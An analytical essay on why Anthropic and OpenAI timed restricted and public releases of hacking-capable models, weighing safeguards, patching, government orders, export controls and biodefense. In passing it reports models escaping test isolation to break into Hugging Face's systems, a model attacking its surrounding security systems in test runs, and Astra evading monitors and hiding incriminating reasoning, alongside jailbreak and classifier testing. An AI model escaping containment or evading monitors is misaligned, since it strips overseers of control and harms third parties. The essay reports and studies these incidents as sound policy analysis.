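Anthropic made a wider release conditional on its own work on safeguards. In April it wrote that "we need to make progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" to block the model's most dangerous outputs. In May it said it had not released a model of this class for lack of strong enough safeguards, and that a general release would follow "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need". On June 2 it repeated the condition, adding that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet.

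Some commentators thought the company was waiting for society's defenses. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, described the plan as preparing the most critical infrastructure first and deciding on broader availability afterwards. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, the official reason for the delay was that the model was dangerous and security researchers needed time to prepare. Willison thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off", although he also quoted the passage about safeguards. On the day of the release, Axios correctly reported that broader access had depended on sufficient safeguards.

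Anthropic never promised to wait until defenders had patched some share of the flaws or secured particular industries. It's easy to assume otherwise, because it announced the restriction and the help for defenders together. Anthropic thought that defending the world's computer systems "might take years" and expected rivals to have similar models long before that, so such a promise would have put it at a serious disadvantage.

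### The release of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that "they are now robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the safeguards against hacking. A simple detector monitors Fable 5's internal activity during every conversation. If it flags anything, a separate language model decides whether to block the request. When a request is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale.

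One of its tests used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit these flaws, though only after an average of 27 turns. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

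Anthropic's stated reasons for the release do not include progress in patching software. The announcement mentions Glasswing's help to defenders, but as an example of the good such models can do. Neither the system card's summary nor its explanation of the cyber safeguards mentions how much software defenders had fixed. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". She did not mention there whether software was safer than in April.

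### The government's order and the return

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

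The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. It objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It also argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

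Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and two models from other developers could identify the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

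On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By Anthropic's account, the dispute was about the strength of the safeguards throughout. Neither the withdrawal nor the return depended on how many flaws defenders had patched or whether hospitals were ready. The order left defenders without their strongest model for two weeks, although it did not cover Mythos Preview.

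### What set the date

Weak defenses, missing safeguards and commercial considerations could each explain why the public had to wait until June. They predict different release dates.

| Explanation | When the release should come | Situation on June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses | Once defenders have patched most serious flaws | At the last count, on May 22, about 2 percent of the estimated serious open-source flaws had patches |
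| Missing safeguards | Soon after new safeguards pass their tests | Testers had found no universal jailbreak |
| Shortage of computing power | Once the model is cheaper to run or capacity has grown | The price was 60 percent lower than for Mythos Preview, but capacity was still tight |
| Stock market listing | In time to impress investors | Anthropic had filed confidentially just over a week earlier |

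The patching figures are strong evidence against the first explanation. Even if maintainers had, between May 22 and June 9, patched every serious flaw that Anthropic had reported or was preparing to report, about two-thirds of the estimated total would still have been unpatched. The new partners in power, water and healthcare had been in the program for only a week.

Early June was also a bad time to release a model without safeguards. The day before the release, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* about the gap between a patch's publication and its installation. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can break into machines that haven't installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches. Many companies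 install patches slowly because they have to test them first and take systems offline. Glasswing was about to produce many more patches, so attackers would have had plenty of these gaps to exploit.

Another possibility is that rivals had caught up, so withholding the model no longer gave defenders a head start. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some skeptics considered GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already launched, equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 4.4 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit, while Mythos Preview completed 9.9. Anthropic still thought that most rivals were at least six months behind.

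However, Fable 5 had safeguards. Anthropic judged its marginal risk by comparing its usefulness to hackers with that of Opus 4.8. A model that gives attackers no more help than they already have passes this test, however poorly the world's software is patched. Patching matters only if someone jailbreaks the model, so better defenses would have done little to bring the June release forward.

Weak defenses help explain the delay. Anthropic feared that a model without safeguards would make it easy for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. With few flaws to exploit, the company would have had much less reason to restrict Mythos Preview in April. This is an inference from Anthropic's argument, but it suggests that much better software security could have led to an earlier release by removing the need to wait for new safeguards.

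Anthropic's conduct fits the second explanation best. In April it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. By May 22 it was letting verified security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against cyber misuse, so at least some of those safeguards were already in place. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. It also blocked many harmless requests and kept business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, accepting the commercial costs of both.

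This explanation doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's statement on June 2 that nobody had developed the safeguards it needed. A week later, it said it had them. Testers had been attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards must have existed in some form on June 2. Part of the reason for the change may be that Anthropic settled for less than it had wanted. On June 2 it described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough". The ones it released were strong but, by its own account, stricter than ideal. It said it had tuned them this way to release the model "both safely and quickly".

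That choice is the clearest sign of commercial pressure. More precise classifiers would have let more legitimate work through, but they would have taken longer to build. Penn told Nolan that Anthropic had wanted to make the model generally available, safely, "as soon as we could".

A shortage of computing power probably mattered too. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. The lower price fits the leaked draft's plan to make the model more efficient first. The Executive Brief describes a theory that new computing deals then made the release possible. Even so, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, with an extension if capacity allowed. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the two-week limit to concerns about computing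 capacity and says that competition later made the limit untenable.

Scarce computing power doesn't explain why only vetted defenders could use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic could have sold limited access to anyone willing to pay a high price. But the shortage may have ruled out a full public release before June, however good the safeguards were. In that case, Anthropic's restraint didn't cause all of the nine-week delay.

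The stock market filing is weaker evidence. A listing and a new model both take months to prepare, so the close timing may be a coincidence. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic would release Fable 5 at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and points to an "economic imperative". This is a more convincing explanation of why Anthropic was eager to release the model than of why it did so on June 9.

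Most likely, Anthropic kept the model from the public for lack of safeguards, then accepted cruder ones than it wanted because it wished to sell the model soon. A shortage of computing power may have prevented a much earlier launch.

Building exploits, the skill that caused the alarm, was still off limits to the public after June. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger program with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals. It has also relaxed its public safeguards a little. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic now allows some vulnerability searches that Fable 5 would have blocked. The reason could just as easily be more precise classifiers as better-patched software. If Anthropic let the public build exploits because defenders had caught up, it would be releasing a dangerous capability in response to society's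 defenses, which it did not do in June.

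## Releases justified as help to cyber defenders

Project Glasswing relied on the idea that defenders need powerful models to repair their software. OpenAI has used the same idea to argue more broadly for release. If society becomes better defended by using AI, a developer that waits for strong defenses withholds the tool that would build them. Here the developer releases first and expects defenses to follow, whereas in risk compensation it speeds up after defenses improve.

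### From iterative deployment to the defender's window

OpenAI has long favored iterative deployment, releasing models in steps so that society can adapt to each one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI and put regulation in place. The policy doesn't specify how long each step should last, so OpenAI could cite it as a reason to release a model now, because people need experience with it, or to wait, because they haven't adapted to the last one.

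By April 2026, OpenAI was applying its doctrine of iterative deployment to hacking. Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security* lists vetted access for defenders, iterative deployment, and long-term investment in software security as the three pillars of OpenAI's cyber strategy. Under the second, OpenAI would release models carefully, watch how people used them, and strengthen its safeguards as attackers tested them. In this version of the doctrine, OpenAI mainly adapts its own protections against misuse.

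OpenAI was also starting to argue that time was short. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), a company representative warned that AI would reshape cybersecurity "whether institutions are ready or not". If that is true, one company gains little by waiting for institutions to be ready.

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the argument its current name in *The Defender's Window*. He expected attackers would soon be able to find old flaws in many systems, but thought defenders could fix those flaws first if they moved quickly. In the longer run, he thought AI might favor defenders, because models could learn to write much more secure code and to prove mathematically that software is safe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, defines the window as a brief period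 in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to automated security work, attributes defenders' head start to two advantages. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers use weaker open-weight ones. A chart in the guide shows defenders' abilities staying flat until organizations adopt continuous AI-driven defense, then rising to match the frontier. OpenAI says the curves are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts, so the chart isn't evidence that defenders will catch up in time.

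Brockman said open-weight models were "only a few months behind the frontier" in cyber capabilities. That leaves defenders very little time, given how slowly open-source maintainers had been patching the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Well-staffed companies can move much faster. OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to a recent effort to fix its own flaws and treated the work with the urgency of a security incident, but few hospitals could do the same.

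*A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI published in late August with more than 100 supporting organizations, urges every organization to put security ahead of everything except critical operations. It asks governments to pay for defenses at essential services that lack staff or money, and frontier developers to provide model access, funding, training and hands-on support. It doesn't ask developers to delay any model until hospitals or water companies have caught up.

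### Access for vetted defenders

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the same month it deployed the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The program gives vetted security teams capabilities that other customers don't get. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) explains the premise that capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

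The program grew through the year. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted security companies and researchers, more capable and more permissive. On August 10, OpenAI widened access for security firms to close a "growing defense gap", according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). By November, its customers included NATO, which used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

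Brockman says OpenAI limited its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. The weakness of outside defenses is therefore a stated reason for the program, and it led OpenAI to give defenders access sooner and everyone else access later. The policy can fairly be described as either speeding up or slowing down release, depending on the group.

Rivalry probably mattered as well. Axios described a race to supply defenders while Anthropic's newest models were caught up in the company's dispute with the government. Defenders are also paying customers, so a company that wants to sell security tools has a commercial reason to say that organizations need them urgently.

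### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 in June because two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to restrict the model to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The US government had never made such a request before a launch. On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies.

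OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* attributes the restriction to the government and argues that such restrictions should not become permanent because they keep the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI complied because it thought complying was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman had told staff much the same thing, according to The Information.

OpenAI cited its own safeguards as evidence that the model was safe. It had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and its classifiers could pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI also judged that the strongest version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. That judgment compared the model's skills in attack and defense and did not cover how well anyone had protected their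 systems.

By August, Sol was publicly available. The episode shows that a government can change a developer's pace for reasons unrelated to patching. OpenAI said it disliked the restriction and was trying to end it, so it would probably have released Sol to the public sooner if the government had not intervened.

### The pause and release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was a stronger test, because OpenAI slowed it down on its own initiative. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber capability, one step above High. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier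 developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns, though Anthropic had already withheld one from general release.

The danger came partly from inside OpenAI, whose models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during earlier cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because of the incident. The new requirements covered isolated test environments, protection for model weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. Patches at other companies could have limited the damage from another escape, but OpenAI did not make any of this work conditional on those patches.

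On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests directed by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it had found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI still considered its safeguards good enough for release. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol, before any separate classifier could block them. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

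OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because most of this evidence came from tests that deliberately pushed the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for defenders, got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor described the early access as a chance for businesses to fix their flaws. A few days would not have been enough for many of them. When OpenAI announced that Astra was coming soon, it was still reporting the two newly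 found browser flaws to the software's maintainers.

The more important limit was on what the public could do with the model. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later. It also expected its safeguards to block more legitimate work at first than it wanted in the long run. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI released the model once it believed it could withhold the dangerous capabilities from the public.

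The table shows the reasons OpenAI gave for its decisions.

| Decision | Outside defenses | Own safeguards | Government | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Weak defenses, as a reason to help defenders first | Vetting and controls on use | Not a stated reason | Brockman later cited open-weight models as a reason for urgency |
| Limited start of GPT-5.6 | Objected that limits keep tools from defenders | Cited for the model's safety | The reason for the limit | Not cited |
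| Slowdown of Astra | Not cited | The main reason | Planned to let agencies test the model | Not cited |
| Release of Astra | Helping defenders was an aim | The main reason | Not a stated reason | Not cited |

Rivals may have influenced OpenAI's decision to release Astra, although OpenAI didn't include them among its reasons. Semafor described the company as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race, and Brockman had expected another capable open-weight model at the end of August. But there is no sign that progress in patching determined the release date.

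### The case for giving everyone the model

Supporters of open weights take the defensive argument further than OpenAI does. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that wide access lets large institutions check smaller attackers. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he argued, governments and big companies can run more of them with their greater computing power.

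The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a more detailed case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more GPUs, the chips that run AI models. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. And they may gain more from AI than attackers do, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization with traditional methods.

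Saxe adds that restrictions mostly hurt defenders, because serious attackers are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer watches for abuse and can block them. They can instead remove the safety training from an open-weight model and train it further for hacking. He therefore wants developers to make their best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly.

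This argument is persuasive for closed models, as long as monitoring works, but weaker for open ones, where nobody can monitor the user. Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models could help attackers, but thinks the alternative is worse, because companies across the democratic world might then run their systems on models under China's indirect control. That is mainly a judgment about dependence on a foreign supplier, and it could be right even if defenders gained nothing from open weights.

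Having many defenders is also less of an advantage than it seems, because one attacker can try thousands of organizations while each organization's security staff protect only their own. OpenAI itself described defenders as often outnumbered in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian officials and security experts, argues that most countries now face more attacks than they can handle. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can.

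Both sides may be right about different flaws. A browser maker's patch protects everyone who installs it, so a few well-equipped defenders can do a lot of good. But Saxe's own list of the weaknesses that let attackers in includes exposed administrator pages, accounts with too many permissions, and missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Each organization has to fix those for itself, so a large technology company's GPUs don't help a hospital that hasn't fixed them.

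Saxe also points out that AI has been able to help with scams for years without transforming crime. He wrote on July 1 that "the sky is not falling." Brockman called the Hugging Face incident a watershed because AI agents had broken into two companies' systems on their own. The incident makes earlier years a less reliable guide to what comes next, though it doesn't refute Saxe, since no criminal was involved.

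### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that dangerous capabilities will spread, but she doesn't conclude that developers should release everything at once. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that wanted to keep a certain hacking skill from terrorists forever would therefore have to control more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that restricting AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows.

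Toner calls the time between a frontier model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". In that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI security tools and planning for recovery from major attacks. Much of this work doesn't require AI.

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases somewhat, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities so that preparation starts sooner. Toner supports the usual practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents lag by months or years. If preparation finished early, there would be less reason for the lag, so under Toner's approach better defenses could justify earlier open releases. This would be deliberate risk compensation, and it might be quite safe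 if the preparation had worked.

Whether defenders gain time when a frontier developer speeds up depends on whether open-weight developers copy its work. Suppose a leading developer gives defenders a new model in January and comparable open weights appear in June, so defenders have a five-month head start. If the leader had taken three months longer to build the model and the open-weight developers had worked independently, the head start would have been only two months. But if those developers learn by copying the leader, their model would have slipped to September and defenders would still have had five months.

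A leading developer could use the first case to argue for going faster. Toner doesn't make that argument, and a good reason to resist it is that if every developer speeds up, new dangers will arrive before society has dealt with the old ones. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI. The approach also isn't meant for the risk of losing control. Humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but it has never had to adapt to machines more capable than itself.

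### Whether this is risk compensation

Let H again be expected harm, D the strength of defenses and P developers' pace. If releasing models helps build defenses, a small increase in pace changes harm by

dH/dP = ∂H/∂P + (∂H/∂D × dD/dP)

The first term is the harm the extra release does directly, and the product is the harm it prevents by strengthening defenses. Risk compensation concerns how pace responds to defenses (dP/dD), whereas OpenAI and Saxe are forecasting how defenses respond to release (dD/dP).

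Risk compensation and the aim of helping defenders can have opposite effects on release speed. A developer that compensates for risk becomes bolder as software gets safer, but one that releases models to help defenders has most reason to hurry when software has many flaws to find. If that is its real reason, better defenses should make its releases less urgent, although they would also make them less dangerous.

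An overly optimistic forecast of defense can still lead to a reckless release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general release would enable $100 million of damage from attacks, and the developer expects defenders to prevent $120 million of damage by using the model, so the release looks worthwhile. If defenders adopt the model half as much as expected, they prevent only $60 million, and the release leaves society $40 million worse off. Overestimating future defenses does the same harm as overestimating a defense does in Trammell's model.

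On the same numbers, the argument supports vetted access better than general release. If vetting gave defenders three-quarters of the expected benefit while letting through a tenth of the damage, society would be $80 million better off, compared with $20 million under general release. The main objection is that vetting misses small organizations. Brockman used the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, many of them probably not exploitable on their own, and fixed them over the next hour. A small clinic might benefit in the same way without applying to a program for security professionals.

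When OpenAI mentions existing defenses in these statements, it almost always calls them inadequate. The open letter says that "status quo security won't be enough", and OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says traditional defenses alone are no longer sufficient. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI noted that many of the people protecting water, electricity and local government systems had small budgets and aging equipment. None of these statements gives improved defenses as a reason for moving faster, and if OpenAI were relying on better defenses, it would be odd to stress their weakness on the day of a release.

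The nearest thing to an exception is OpenAI's definition of Critical capability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short, partly because it could not produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers in OpenAI's tests. The browsers' defenses therefore helped determine how OpenAI classified the model, and so which safeguards it had to have.

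Better defenses could lower a model's classification in the same way. If browsers and operating systems had been much harder to attack, a model as skilled as Astra might have stayed below the Critical level and OpenAI might have released it sooner, though the Hugging Face incident would probably still have caused some delay. Patching a neglected hospital network would not have lowered the classification, because the definition counts only well-protected systems.

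## Biosecurity and compute controls in developers' stated reasons

Stronger defenses against pandemics and tighter controls on AI chips could have opposite effects on developers' pace. A vaccine stockpile makes releasing a dangerous model less harmful, so it could encourage a developer to go ahead. Export controls hold back foreign competitors, and Amodei argues that this gives American companies room to slow down. Anthropic asks governments for both, but Amodei's case for slowing down relies on export controls.

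### Barriers to a biological attack

Even with a model's help, an attacker has to get materials, do the laboratory work and cause an outbreak that health authorities fail to contain. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June, sorts defenses against such an attack into three layers:

- Prevention includes stricter laboratory rules and screening by companies that make DNA to order, which would check both the sequence and the customer.
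- Detection relies on disease surveillance that can pick up any pathogen, including one nobody has seen before, and on laboratories that can trace where it came from.
- Preparedness covers stockpiles of respirators, buildings that spread less airborne disease, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine.

The framework would also require developers to publish, every six months, an estimate of the risk that remains after their own safeguards. Outside barriers could lower that estimate, as they could under Anthropic's own policy, but Anthropic doesn't ask developers to account for them separately.

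Another proposed rule would make risk compensation easier to detect. A developer would have to publish a system card whenever it publicly released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. If a company loosened its biology filters because DNA screening had improved, it would have to disclose the weaker filters and explain how they changed its risk assessment.

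### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use biological weapons. According to *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler 2025), before releasing the model Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous questions, added defenses against universal jailbreaks, and tightened security with more than 100 controls by its own count. None of these measures depends on a DNA supplier or a health agency.

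Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, considers whether the alarm might be premature because few people want to carry out such an attack and laboratory materials may be harder to get than knowledge. But Anthropic had considered the difficulty of getting materials, and one of its tests covered whether the model could help someone acquire them. If DNA suppliers screened orders more thoroughly, a model of the same ability would be less useful for getting around the screening, so it could score lower on such a test and its developer might classify it as less dangerous. Better defenses could have the same effect under OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, which refers to hardened systems.

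Anthropic also relaxed its security standard for insider theft that month. Adler thinks the company weakened its commitment just in time to formally comply with it. Anthropic's justification had nothing to do with how well protected the public was.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that whether someone can misuse AI to build a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". Taken literally, this leaves no role for barriers outside the developers' control. He was probably simplifying, since Anthropic wants governments to build many such barriers, but if he thinks mainly in these terms, he is unlikely to speed up development because of a new stockpile. Neither his essay nor the Opus 4 release tests how Anthropic would respond to a large improvement in biological defenses.

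### What developers ask for and fund

Anthropic could be asking for better defenses as a condition for going faster, as a backstop in case its own safeguards fail, or as protection against other companies' models. The framework supports the last two readings. It recommends making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from "wherever the capability originates", and predicts that AI hacking skills will spread far beyond the few developers its proposed rules would cover. It also describes model testing and weight security as the "upstream end" of biological defense and the outside barriers as their "societal complement".

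The framework doesn't make stronger public defenses a condition for faster development. But under one of its cyber proposals, the government would help developers build user vetting and misuse monitoring so that they could responsibly give hacking capabilities to large numbers of defenders. This would speed up access by controlling who uses a model, so it is closer to a developer safeguard than to a public defense such as patched software.

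Anthropic offers no such condition for biology, perhaps because it would have to wait much longer for the defenses to be ready. Serious software flaws took about two weeks to patch, whereas, according to the framework, surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed money to a similar idea. In October 2025 it made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and technical work on AI resilience. OpenAI compared the resilience work to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. That industry permanently protects against everyone's mistakes and attacks, so the comparison suggests a backstop more than a condition for release.

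AI companies could argue, as OpenAI does about hacking, that releasing models sooner helps defenders. Anthropic wants governments to use AI to find drugs and vaccines faster, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, suggests that quicker drug approvals could help with biodefense. But he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, including testing. Unless regulators speed up, releasing a model a few months earlier would do little for the supply of medicines before rival models caught up.

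Anthropic points out that biological defenses also protect against natural outbreaks and conventional bioterrorism. Neither depends on how fast AI companies move, so developers can't offset this part of the benefit by speeding up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm from outbreaks is 100, of which 60 has nothing to do with AI and 40 comes from AI-assisted attacks. If better defenses halve both parts, but developers then take enough extra risk to bring the AI part back to 40, the total still falls to 70.

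| | Before | Better defenses, same pace | Better defenses, faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm unrelated to AI | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Harm from AI-assisted attacks | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 |

The offset is 100 percent for AI-assisted attacks but only 40 percent overall. The investment would backfire only if developers pushed the AI-assisted part above 70. Risk compensation is therefore a weaker argument against vaccines and surveillance than against a defense that works only against AI-assisted attacks.

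### No planned head start for biology

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that nobody should count on a repeat of April 2026, when Anthropic gave software defenders early access to Mythos Preview. SecureBio, which tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, calls that episode "an ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. The government also improvised in June, when it became worried about Fable 5 and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model.

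SecureBio tracks AI progress in biology with an index that combines several tests, from help with failed laboratory experiments to writing code that operates laboratory machines. Newer models sometimes score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers have taught them to refuse risky requests, but the overall trend is upward. A reader of SecureBio's post asked how anyone could show that a higher score makes a novice more dangerous in a real laboratory, where much of the work is physical. SecureBio partly concedes the difficulty in the post, saying that biological danger will probably grow gradually, with no single clear threshold.

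This makes it harder to decide when a head start should begin. It is also less clear what defenders would do with one. Mythos Preview could find a software flaw and help the software's owner fix it, while a biology model that identifies a dangerous pathogen doesn't supply a tested vaccine. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

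SecureBio asks mainly for better warning and control:

- Independent biological testing of every model that the government buys or uses.
- Standard tests, so that scores from different models and years mean the same thing.
- A national system that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default.

These measures would help officials decide whether a release was safe, but they wouldn't make the population less vulnerable to an outbreak.

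To encourage testing, SecureBio proposes legal protection for developers that submit their models and deal with the risks testers find. This resembles the liability shield that the racing studies gave reason to worry about, because it would reduce a danger to the company itself. Requiring developers to fix those risks limits the problem, but wouldn't cover risks that the tests missed. Anthropic opposes this kind of exchange in its framework, arguing that complying with federal AI rules should not by itself give a developer immunity or a safe harbor under existing state law.

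### How export controls could make slowing affordable

Export controls limit how quickly companies in other countries can build a model like one already released, but they don't make the released model less dangerous. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

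In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said he expected smuggling to continue and that the rules had never really been meant to keep a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had just alarmed policymakers in Washington, probably had about 50,000. A million chips would be harder to obtain because they would cost tens of billions of dollars. The rules have also had gaps. In 2022 the United States restricted chips based on both their computing power and the speed of their connections to one another, so a version with slower connections was still legal to sell to China until the government tightened the rules in 2023.

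Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. He said acceleration leaves less time to be careful, while export controls "widen the gap and give us a larger buffer". He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

Amodei has kept to this argument since. In June 2026 he said export controls had played a major part in the American lead and called for tighter ones. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the essay says that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead allows, so they should keep that lead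 as large as possible. In November, Amodei again called for both talks with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls".

This is the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. If Amodei is right, dP/dD is negative for export controls, so stronger defenses lead to a slower pace. The race models can allow for both effects, because a vaccine lowers the hazard while an export control weakens the competition. In Gan's model, for example, labs put far less computing power into capability research when two of them race than when three do.

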